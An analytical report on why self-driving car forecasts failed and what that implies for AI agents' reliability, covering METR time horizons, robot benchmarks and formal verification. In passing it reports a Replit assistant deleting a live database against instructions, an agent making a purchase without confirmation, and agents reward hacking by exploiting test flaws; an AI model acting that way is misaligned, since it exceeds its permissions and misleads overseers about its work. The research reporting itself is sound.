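Investors could put large sums into these companies without believing the dates. Suppose a fund invests $1 billion in a company that it thinks has a 10% chance of making that stake worth $20 billion. The fund expects to double its money on average, even though it thinks the company has a 90% chance of failing. Christiano makes the same point about valuations. An outsider can therefore mistake an investment in the company for confidence in the date.

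Companies still announce ambitious targets. In February 2026 Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said the company was on track to provide more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. In October it reported more than 500,000, so it would have had to double its weekly rides in about ten weeks.

The press then chose which claims to repeat. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes a 2015 Guardian headline, "From 2020 you will become a permanent backseat driver", and a 2016 Business Insider headline that predicted 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020.

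Headlines like these could appear even if nobody exaggerated. Suppose ten companies make honest estimates that scatter around 2025 with a standard deviation of four years. On average, the earliest estimate will be about one and a half standard deviations before 2025, or around 2019. If the press reports only that estimate, readers will see a date about six years earlier than the typical one.

But this kind of selection explains only part of what happened. Ford, GM, Nissan and Tesla, some of the largest companies in the business, all announced dates between 2017 and 2021, so the press did not have to search for an unusually bold forecast.

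Missing a date also carried little legal risk, judging by the main American rulings on Tesla in 2024 and 2025. In September 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a shareholder lawsuit over Tesla's self-driving claims, partly because securities law protects forecasts that come with adequate warnings. Claims about a product's current state were riskier. In August 2025 another judge there allowed buyers of the software to sue as a group, partly over Tesla's claim that its cars had all the hardware needed for self-driving, but did not decide who was right.

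California's Department of Motor Vehicles went further in December 2025, when it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. It delayed the penalty to give Tesla time to correct its marketing. None of these decisions treated a date that Tesla missed as a binding promise. An executive therefore took less legal risk by saying that cars would drive themselves next year than by saying that they already could.

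### Mistaking a first step for most of the journey

Incentives can explain why executives announced early dates, but not why so many other people believed them. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blames mistaken ideas about intelligence. She opens her paper with the failed forecasts for 2020, then describes four fallacies that she thinks lead people to expect too much of AI.

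The most relevant mistake is the "first-step fallacy", a name the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People see a machine do something impressive and assume it is partway along a continuous path to general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Someone who watched a car drive itself around Palo Alto in 2014 could easily make the same mistake and assume that the remaining work was more of what the engineers had already done.

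The monkey is an imperfect comparison for self-driving cars. Climbing higher trees will never get anyone to the moon, but the project that put Google's Priuses on the road in 2010 did produce Waymo's robotaxis. Tesla also got from driver assistance to a driverless service, roughly a decade after Musk began promising one. Both companies' early steps were in the right direction, but the optimists misjudged how much of the distance those steps had covered. A long run of ordinary miles gives an observer very little evidence of that.

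Another fallacy Mitchell describes is that what people find easy will also be easy for machines. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Drivers usually need less than a second to spot a cyclist or guess that a pedestrian is about to step out, so Ng's rule implied that driving would be one of the first jobs AI automated.

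The 2016 survey contains good evidence of this fallacy. The researchers surveyed gave even odds that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee within six years. They expected it to take 43 years for AI to routinely prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals. When Zhang and colleagues checked in January 2022, no robot had met the laundry standard. AI systems are already proving important theorems, about three decades ahead of the forecast.

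Mitchell also warns against describing programs with words for human abilities. She borrows the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then credited it with understanding. Buyers could similarly take the name "Full Self-Driving" as a description of what the software did.

The remaining fallacy she describes, that intelligence needs a brain but not a body, matters less here because carmakers always intended their software to control a physical car. But they may have underestimated how much a human driver's judgment depends on a lifetime of moving around among other people.

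These fallacies help to explain why early dates sounded plausible, but a forecaster cannot use them to work out how late a technology will be. Not everyone fell for them. The engineers Christiano met had seen more impressive demonstrations than almost anyone, but they had also seen what happened on all the other drives, and they were the most sceptical people he spoke to.

Mitchell's own expectations have not held up so far. She thought AI would probably keep cycling between "springs" of optimism and "winters" in which funding dries up. She quotes McDermott's 1984 warning that money for the whole field might vanish if "autonomous vehicles fail to roll". The vehicles did not arrive on time, and most American carmakers gave up on robotaxis, but investors have since put far more money into AI than ever before.

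## Is driving easier than the work expected of AI agents?

Almost any adult can learn to drive, but very few people can do original research, so it seems natural to expect AI to master driving first. By that reasoning, if cars still cannot drive themselves everywhere, AI that can do every kind of skilled work must be a long way off.

In May 2019 Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, gave a compact version of this argument:

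1. An AI with human-level general intelligence could drive a car at least as well as a person.
2. Driving at that level is 30 to 50 years away.
3. General intelligence is therefore at least 30 to 50 years away too.

For the second step, Brooks relied on a journalist's quote from Chris Urmson, who by then ran Aurora. Urmson said that driverless cars would join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks gave this forecast great weight because Urmson had spent more than ten years building such cars and was not a "grumpy old professor". Counting from 2019, driverless cars would arrive between 2049 and 2069, and general intelligence no sooner.

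The logic is sound if the definition of AGI includes driving, because AI cannot have every human ability before it can drive like a person. The chance of AGI by any given year therefore cannot be higher than the chance of human-level driving by that year. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035 and human-level driving only 30% has made inconsistent estimates. They could fix this by lowering the first number, as Brooks would, or by raising the second, perhaps because they expect AI researchers to help finish the driving software.

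The inequality also doesn't limit how soon an AI that cannot drive could arrive. A system that writes software or proves theorems but cannot drive is not AGI under this definition, and many forecasts about AI agents concern systems of this kind.

The second step is weaker. A reader of Brooks's blog replied with other statements by Urmson, including one from April 2019 that driverless cars would be deployed on a small scale within five years and then "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks answered that Urmson clearly meant Level 5. The fuller quotation reads more like a forecast of how quickly driverless cars would spread, which depends on factories and how often people replace their cars as well as on software. If so, Brooks mistook a forecast about adoption for one about ability. Urmson was right about small-scale deployment, since Waymo opened its service in 2020, but he also expected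 tens of thousands of such vehicles within five years, which was far too many.

Brooks went on to call 18 AI experts "wildly optimistic" about AGI. The writer Martin Ford had interviewed them for a book, and the average date they gave was about 2099. That is 30 years after the end of Urmson's range, so 2099 could be right even if AGI can't arrive before 2069. Brooks's criticism therefore also depends on his claim that driving is a "very low bound" and most other human abilities are much harder for a machine. His own answer to Ford was 2200, and he later wished he had said 2300.

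### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used self-driving cars as part of a longer calculation in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), written for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less. They listed ten things that must all happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The right-hand column below is an illustration added for this report and explained further down.

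| Step | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% | 90% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 60% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 80% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 90% |
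| War does not derail progress | 70% | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 9% |

Driving is part of their evidence for the first figure. They call it "child's play" compared with AGI, and point out that people have trained rats and goldfish to steer small vehicles. They also list 31 forecasts of self-driving cars, the oldest from 1940, and grade 27 as too optimistic and the other four as undecided. They conclude that AI still lacks something fundamental, but put the chance that someone will find it in time at 60%.

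Driving is also relevant to the second figure. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, played 44 million games in nine hours, because a computer can play and score a game almost instantly. A self-driving car has to gather much of its experience on real roads at the speed of traffic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect many jobs to be like driving in this respect. For example, if an AI learning to cook has to improve with each soufflé before baking the next, it can't bake a hundred any faster than a person can.

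Even so, the record of self-driving cars has little effect on the 0.4% estimate. If the algorithms were certain to arrive, the total would rise only to 0.7%, and if fast learning were certain too, it would reach 1.7%. The lowest probability in the table, 16%, concerns the cost of computing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and that matching it with 2023 chips would cost about $1 million an hour. Someone who thinks cars are irrelevant to AGI, but accepts this estimate and the rest of the table, should still think transformative AGI by 2043 is very unlikely.

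The main objection is to multiplying the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps with an 80% chance each give a total of only 11%. Multiplying is valid if each probability is estimated given that all the earlier steps succeeded, but people find it hard to take full account of those successes. A world that already has the algorithms for AGI, for example, could put vast numbers of AI researchers to work on cheaper computing and better robots. The illustration raises only the probabilities of the four technical steps that such researchers might speed up, leaving the first step and the five risks of derailment unchanged, and the total rises about 22-fold.

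Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did allow for this. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does and face a higher risk of war. But they doubted AI would greatly speed up progress in chips, because they thought chips were running into physical limits. The disagreement is therefore about how much AI can help with the later steps.

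There is also a risk of counting the same failure twice. If self-driving cars were late because experience on real roads is slow and expensive to collect, the delay is evidence about the second step and gives much less reason to think that the basic algorithms are missing (the first step).

### What a goldfish finds easy

The roboticist Hans Moravec drew almost the opposite conclusion from the abilities of animals. In 1988 he observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. He attributed this to evolution: animals have been finding their way around obstacles for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that it feels effortless. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are slow and clumsy at it, so machines can match them more easily. On this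 view, now called Moravec's paradox, a goldfish's ability to steer is no reason to think that steering is simple.

Christiano also argued in 2023, after losing his bet on ten cities, that driving could easily be as hard for a machine as engineering or science, or harder, because people evolved to perceive the world and react to it quickly. He denied that this was an excuse made up afterward, since the idea that science is clearly hard and perception probably easy had gone out of fashion long before 2016.

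The view that driving is easier than intellectual work must still have had some support that year, since the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed expected AI to drive trucks about three decades before it could routinely prove publishable theorems.

Moravec's paradox predicts the order in which machines will gain abilities, not the dates, and the order has exceptions. Software could recognise faces and transcribe speech long before it could help with research mathematics, even though the paradox says perception is harder for machines than abstract reasoning. A shortage of examples to learn from may explain part of the pattern. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) note in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* that language models benefit from the enormous amount of text on the internet. Robots have no comparable record of how to grip a wet plate. If a shortage of examples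 is the main problem, it should ease as more robots and cars come into use. The disadvantage would last longer if the main problem is matching skills that humans gained through half a billion years of evolution.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a precise limit on how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a standard estimate. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it ever since.

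The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled it and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

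Robotaxis were still confined to mapped areas at the time, and no company had a Level 5 car. AI had helped to settle perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics before it could drive anywhere a person can, which most adults learn to do in a few months. This is very hard to reconcile with the idea that driving is an easy task that machines will master long before they do serious intellectual work.

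However, Alpöge did a good deal of the work, so the proof does not show that AI can do a mathematician's whole job alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

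The comparison also depends on the kind of driving. Waymo was carrying the public without a driver, within set limits, in 2020, about six years before the proof. No AI could contribute to mathematics at this level then. Level 5 driving has not arrived, and the proof does not show when AI will be able to replace a mathematician entirely. Brooks's first step still holds, because an AI that cannot drive lacks a human ability. His claim that driving is a very low bound is much weaker. How hard people find a task is a poor guide to when a machine will manage it, so forecasters cannot use the state of self-driving cars to judge how far away automated research or programming is.

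### A computer that has to fit in a car

Mathematicians' software also works under much easier conditions than a car's. If a car's software computed for five seconds before braking, a car going 30 miles per hour would travel 220 feet in that time. The computer has to be on board, because a connection to a data centre can be slow or fail, as mobile networks did in the San Francisco power cut.

A self-driving car's computer has to run on the car's battery. The computer that Tesla introduced in 2019 could perform 144 trillion operations per second on less than 100 watts. Suppose an electric car has a 60-kilowatt-hour battery, enough for ten hours in city traffic. A 100-watt computer would use one kilowatt-hour in that time, or less than 2% of the battery. A computer that drew ten times as much power would use a sixth of the battery, and one that drew a hundred times as much would drain it in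 six hours even if the car never moved. Much of the progress in language models came from making them vastly larger, but carmakers could enlarge their models only as far as the chips in their cars allowed.

These limits apply much less to training the software than to running it. A company can train a large model in a data centre and then use it to train a smaller one for the car. Chips also do more computation per watt every few years. But at any given time, the model in the car will be much smaller than the best one in a data centre.

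An AI agent working on mathematics can use the data centre directly and take as long as it needs, whereas a car gets one attempt at each junction and has to make it at once. In August 2026, a few months before Alpöge's proof, a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In one attempt, about 60 copies of Claude worked for a day and a half, ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of small programs. They did not prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that they found a new result about the closely related zeta function as an unintended by-product. Their failed ideas used up only computing time.

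Much of the work people expect of AI agents is more like the mathematics. A programmer can test code before anyone uses it, and a lawyer can redraft a contract. Agents may still turn out to be too unreliable for such work, but they won't have to act as quickly as a self-driving car. Time pressure doesn't depend simply on whether work is mental or physical. An air traffic controller works at a screen but has to make decisions as quickly as a driver, while a robot sorting parcels can usually stop and try again.

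### What remains for physical work

Robotics falls somewhere between driving and mathematics, and general-purpose language models have recently become surprisingly good at controlling robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published five days after the Riemann proof, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models had five practice runs at each of ten tasks. They were then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts, and could keep only the notes and code they had written during practice.

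OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. The models did much worse at housework. In 90 attempts, they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack and no laundry into the washing machine.

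These results also count against the strongest version of Moravec's paradox, because a model built largely for language learned to operate a body with very little practice. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot-evaluation company Playground, ranks two language models above all software designed specifically for robots. Across 21 language models, those better at coding were usually better at controlling robots too. Playground measures progress by the best system's odds of outscoring an older robot model. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. If progress at desk work carries over to robots this readily, physical work may not lag as far behind as the history of cars suggests.

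Simulations make the models look more capable than they are, though. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested an earlier OpenAI model on 12 benchmarks. When the model was allowed ten times the usual number of steps, its success rate on one difficult set, RoboDojo, roughly tripled to 82%, because it detected its mistakes and tried again. This worked less well on real robots, because motors have limits, some mistakes are dangerous, and events continue while the model is thinking. In a trial where the simulated scene also kept changing during that time, as the scene around a car always does, the model's picture of it could be out of date before the model acted.

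The models are also slow. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) timed the same model at 8 to 28 minutes per episode on two benchmarks, roughly nine or ten times as long as specialised software took. One remedy is to let a small, fast model handle most of the movement. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), this cut the text and images the large model had to process by almost half. Waymo's cars divide the work in a similar way.

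The best language model in Playground's comparison completes one in ten of the hardest tasks with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115, or about $230 an hour. The system is still far below human level, yet it costs nine times the hourly limit Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set for transformative AGI.

Good judgment in text does not reliably carry over to controlling a robot either. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written questions and then by having them control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The situations were designed to provoke failures, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but a written test alone would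 not have revealed the problem.

Brooks's inequality therefore still applies to forecasts that AI will soon do nearly every job, because those jobs include driving and housework. Forecasts about household robots have been no more accurate than those about self-driving cars. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who promised in 2005 that every Korean home would have a robot by 2020.

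Playground projects that if the pace since September holds for another year, the best language model will finish about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, each taking about three minutes and costing $12. At the pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter of them. Anyone who expects robots to take over most physical work within a few years is relying heavily on the faster pace, and the evidence for that pace so far is three months of benchmark results.

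## Do AI agents face the same slow gains in reliability?

Karpathy thinks AI agents face the same slow gains wherever mistakes do serious harm. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, he compared driving with production software, the code that customers depend on. A program that someone writes for fun can fail without much harm, but one mistake in production software can open a security hole and leak the personal data of millions of people. He therefore expects production software to need one added nine of reliability after another, from 90% to 99% to 99.9% and so on.

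Karpathy estimated that agents would take about a decade, in response to claims that 2025 would be the year of agents. He used Claude and OpenAI's Codex every day and found them impressive, but did not think they could do the job of an employee or an intern, because they forgot what people told them and were poor at using a computer. When Patel asked why fixing this would take ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said the problems seemed solvable but difficult. His estimate was an intuition from about 15 years of seeing how AI predictions turned out.

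Karpathy's estimate of a decade includes time for agents to gain missing abilities as well as to become more reliable. He thinks researchers have tried to build complete agents too early more than once. At OpenAI he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Because it pressed keys almost at random, it rarely earned a reward and could hardly learn. Such agents became practical only when developers could build them on large language models. If another advance of that size gives agents a lasting memory, some of the work Karpathy expects to fill the decade could be finished sooner, but agents would still need to become more reliable.

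### More accurate, but not much more consistent

The most direct evidence that reliability improves slowly comes from a Princeton University paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Its concept of reliability draws on fields such as aviation and nuclear power and has four dimensions, measured by twelve metrics.

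| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Faulty tools, altered data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
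| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is its ability to state higher confidence on tasks where it succeeds than on tasks where it fails.

The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, where it can change bookings and issue refunds. Every agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

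Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. Calibration got noticeably better, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. But agents that could solve a task still often failed when they tried it again. Most handled broken tools well, yet a harmless change of wording could still hurt the performance of many. On GAIA, some of the newest models had become worse at telling their successes from their failures.

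These results do not show that agents gain nines slowly, because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measured reliability separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds one time in ten and an agent that succeeds nine times in ten both score 0.64. An agent could improve from the first rate to the second, and so fail a ninth as often, without becoming more consistent. Karpathy's nines would increase with that improvement because they measure how often an agent fails.

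Two-ninths of the overall score also depends on whether an agent takes the same steps and uses similar amounts of time and money on every run. This consistency may matter to an auditor, but a passenger waiting for a refund mostly cares about getting the right amount.

The study's findings on errors that cannot be undone are more worrying. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without asking its user to confirm. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Severe violations were rare, but the researchers left safety out of the overall score because averaging can hide rare disasters.

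The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The benchmarks are also too small to show whether an agent succeeds 99% or 99.9% of the time. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, and failing one task lowers an agent's score by almost 4 percentage points. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to cars, an agent must complete about 300 different tasks without a failure for a tester to be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 99% of the time, and about 3,000 for 99.9%.

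### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures how difficult a task an agent can complete. Its researchers Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length means how long the task takes a person, and the agent is usually several times faster when it succeeds.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The professionals are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that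 would take a new employee two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

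The doubling time is better established than the 27-hour horizon. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR happened to hire unusually fast or slow people, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon between 12 and 62 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, an error of that size equals only about four months of progress.

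### What 27 hours means for a nine

A 50% success rate is far from a product, so the 27 hours have to be converted into something more like a nine. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to do this in 2025. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, however long it has been working. If h is the 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is then

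2^(−t/h)

and the longest task it completes with success rate s is h · log₂(1/s). This is the same kind of formula as the one for the chance that a car drives a given distance without a death.

With h at 27 hours, an agent would have an 80% chance of success on tasks of up to about 8.7 hours, but tasks would have to be no longer than 23 minutes for a 99% chance. For short tasks, the failure rate is roughly proportional to t/h, so cutting the failure rate tenfold on tasks of a fixed length requires h to be ten times as long, which is log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, adding another nine of reliability takes about a year.

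Karpathy's team at Tesla took roughly 20 to 30 months to add each nine of reliability. If the doubling time went back to seven months, agents would gain a nine about every 23 months, almost the same pace. Whether agents become reliable as slowly as self-driving cars did therefore depends heavily on whether the recent acceleration lasts.

Ord's model overestimates the 80% horizons that METR measured for GPT-5 and o3. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR measured 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the prediction is 30 minutes and the measurement was 20.

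A more cautious conversion uses METR's own curve, which gives the success rate on a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ). Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons imply a b of about 0.81. The right-hand column below assumes that today's best models have the same b.

| Chance of success | Longest task, Ord's model | Longest task, METR's curve |
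|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes | 20 seconds |

On METR's curve, cutting an AI agent's failure rate tenfold, such as from 10% to 1%, requires a time horizon (the length of tasks it can complete at a given success rate) about 17 times as long. At the current pace, that takes 15 months, which is still less time than Tesla has needed for the same improvement in its self-driving software.

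The lower rows are rough estimates. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to look like the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Both estimates of the 99% horizon fall in that range, where a task's length is a poor predictor of whether an agent will succeed.

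METR's data also contradict the idea that agents fail at random. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, only about one task in 32 would have given the same result six times in a row. Its success depended mostly on which task it was given. This probably explains why Ord's model overestimates the 80% horizon, since an agent will fail some short tasks however often it tries.

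How soon AI agents will be reliable enough depends heavily on the standard they have to meet. In Ord's model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon makes a task-ending mistake about once every 39 hours of human work. American drivers go about 17,500 hours between reported crashes, if they average 30 miles per hour. To match that, agents would need to fail 450 times less often, which would take until about the middle of 2029 if each tenfold reduction takes a year. But to replace a person in most jobs, an agent only needs to be as reliable as the people who do the job now, and few professionals go 17,500 hours, more than eight years of full-time work, without getting a task wrong. METR's human testers sometimes fail too, and ErnestScribbler found that taking their failures into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

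### Tests and second tries

Christiano made a similar argument in 2023, when he wrote about losing his bet on robotaxis. He thought driving was unusual even among human jobs because most of it is easy and success depends on avoiding mistakes in rare dangerous moments. Software engineers can check and correct their work instead of relying on a long series of snap judgments. He saw little reason to expect poor reliability to slow the automation of software engineering as much as it had slowed self-driving cars.

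Retrying can make an AI agent much more reliable. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, each try is independent, and a test catches every failure. The chance that ten tries all fail is 1 in 1,024, so with up to ten tries the agent would succeed about 99.9% of the time. A self-driving car can't rely on retries, because its first failure may be a crash.

In practice, the tries are not independent. GPT-5 never succeeded on about a third of the two-hour tasks, so unlimited retries would raise its success rate on those tasks from about half to about two-thirds, which is still short of the first nine (90%).

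Tests also accept some wrong answers. If the agent is right half the time and the test accepts 10% of its wrong answers, about 91% of the accepted answers will be right, and more retries won't raise that figure. Reaching 99.9% would require a test that accepts only about 0.1% of wrong answers, so most of the effort of adding nines of reliability would go into improving the test rather than the agent.

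When an agent cannot do a task, retrying makes it more likely that a wrong answer will be accepted. With the same test, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten wrong answers passes. Agents can also learn to exploit flaws in a test instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches its results for signs of this, and several people review each suspicious run.

A company could have other agents check an agent's work. If three agents were each wrong 10% of the time, independently, all three would be wrong on only one task in a thousand. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites recent experiments in which agents based on the same model tended to fail together. If they always made the same mistakes, three agents would be no better than one. Waymo's fleet had the same tendency to fail together in the San Francisco power cut.

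A person can also check an agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues think coding assistants became popular despite their unreliability because a programmer approves their work before it takes effect. As with driver assistance, the reviewer has less reason to stay alert as the system improves. When an agent is right 90% of the time, one in ten pieces of work contains a mistake. At 99.9%, only one in a thousand does. Google's employees stopped watching the road under similar conditions, although a programmer whose attention lapses can at least reread the code.

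### Proof instead of mileage

For some properties of software, a proof can replace both a reviewer and a long test. In October 2026 Anthropic described a project with the company Theorem in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found in them. Such work used to be so slow that experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

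Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death would show only that a self-driving car is probably no more dangerous than human drivers. By contrast, a proof that software has a particular property rules out violations of that property for every input the proof covers, including rare ones that no tester would have thought of.

A proof also makes the agent's own reliability matter much less. If Claude writes a hundred faulty proofs and one good one, the checking program rejects the hundred. Pan and colleagues stress that evidence from experience may no longer hold once a company changes the model, its data or its tools, while a proof about a piece of code remains valid whichever model wrote it, as long as the code and the proof's assumptions stay the same.

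Proofs are limited because someone has to state exactly what should be true. In one of Anthropic's examples, which involves a library for RISC-V computer chips, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover larger inputs or show that the library gives the right answers. A proof that Waymo's cars would always follow their rule for dark traffic signals would not have prevented the jams in San Francisco, because the rule did not limit how many cars could request help at once.

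Mathematics suits this method best because the theorem is the specification. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what the Riemann hypothesis states, so the Lean and Mathlib communities could certify November's proof without trusting Claude. Nobody can write a formal definition of a fair contract or a clear report.

### What the tests leave out

Much of what makes code acceptable is also hard to specify. It should be easy to read, fit the rest of the project and not create work for the project's maintainers. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them into the project. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published with the model.

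The share of a model's code changes that could be merged is a good measure of the gap between a demo and a product. Public models can now complete some tasks that take a skilled person more than three working days, but about half of the best model's changes would not be good enough to merge. To reach 90% reliability, the first nine, it would have to fail about a fifth as often. In its own work, METR also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

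A rejected change is a much smaller failure than a crash, though. The maintainer loses some time, and the agent can revise the change. Maintainers also reject changes written by people, so an agent that scores well below 100% could still match a competent programmer.

Companies have found similar results in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much coding agents help its researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. So the same agents can be nearly ready for one part of a job and far from ready for another.

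The tasks that agents can handle also get much shorter when a company needs them to succeed more than half the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the companies' internal data with an extrapolation of METR's trend that puts the 80% horizon, the length of task agents complete 80% of the time, at 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the horizon at Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

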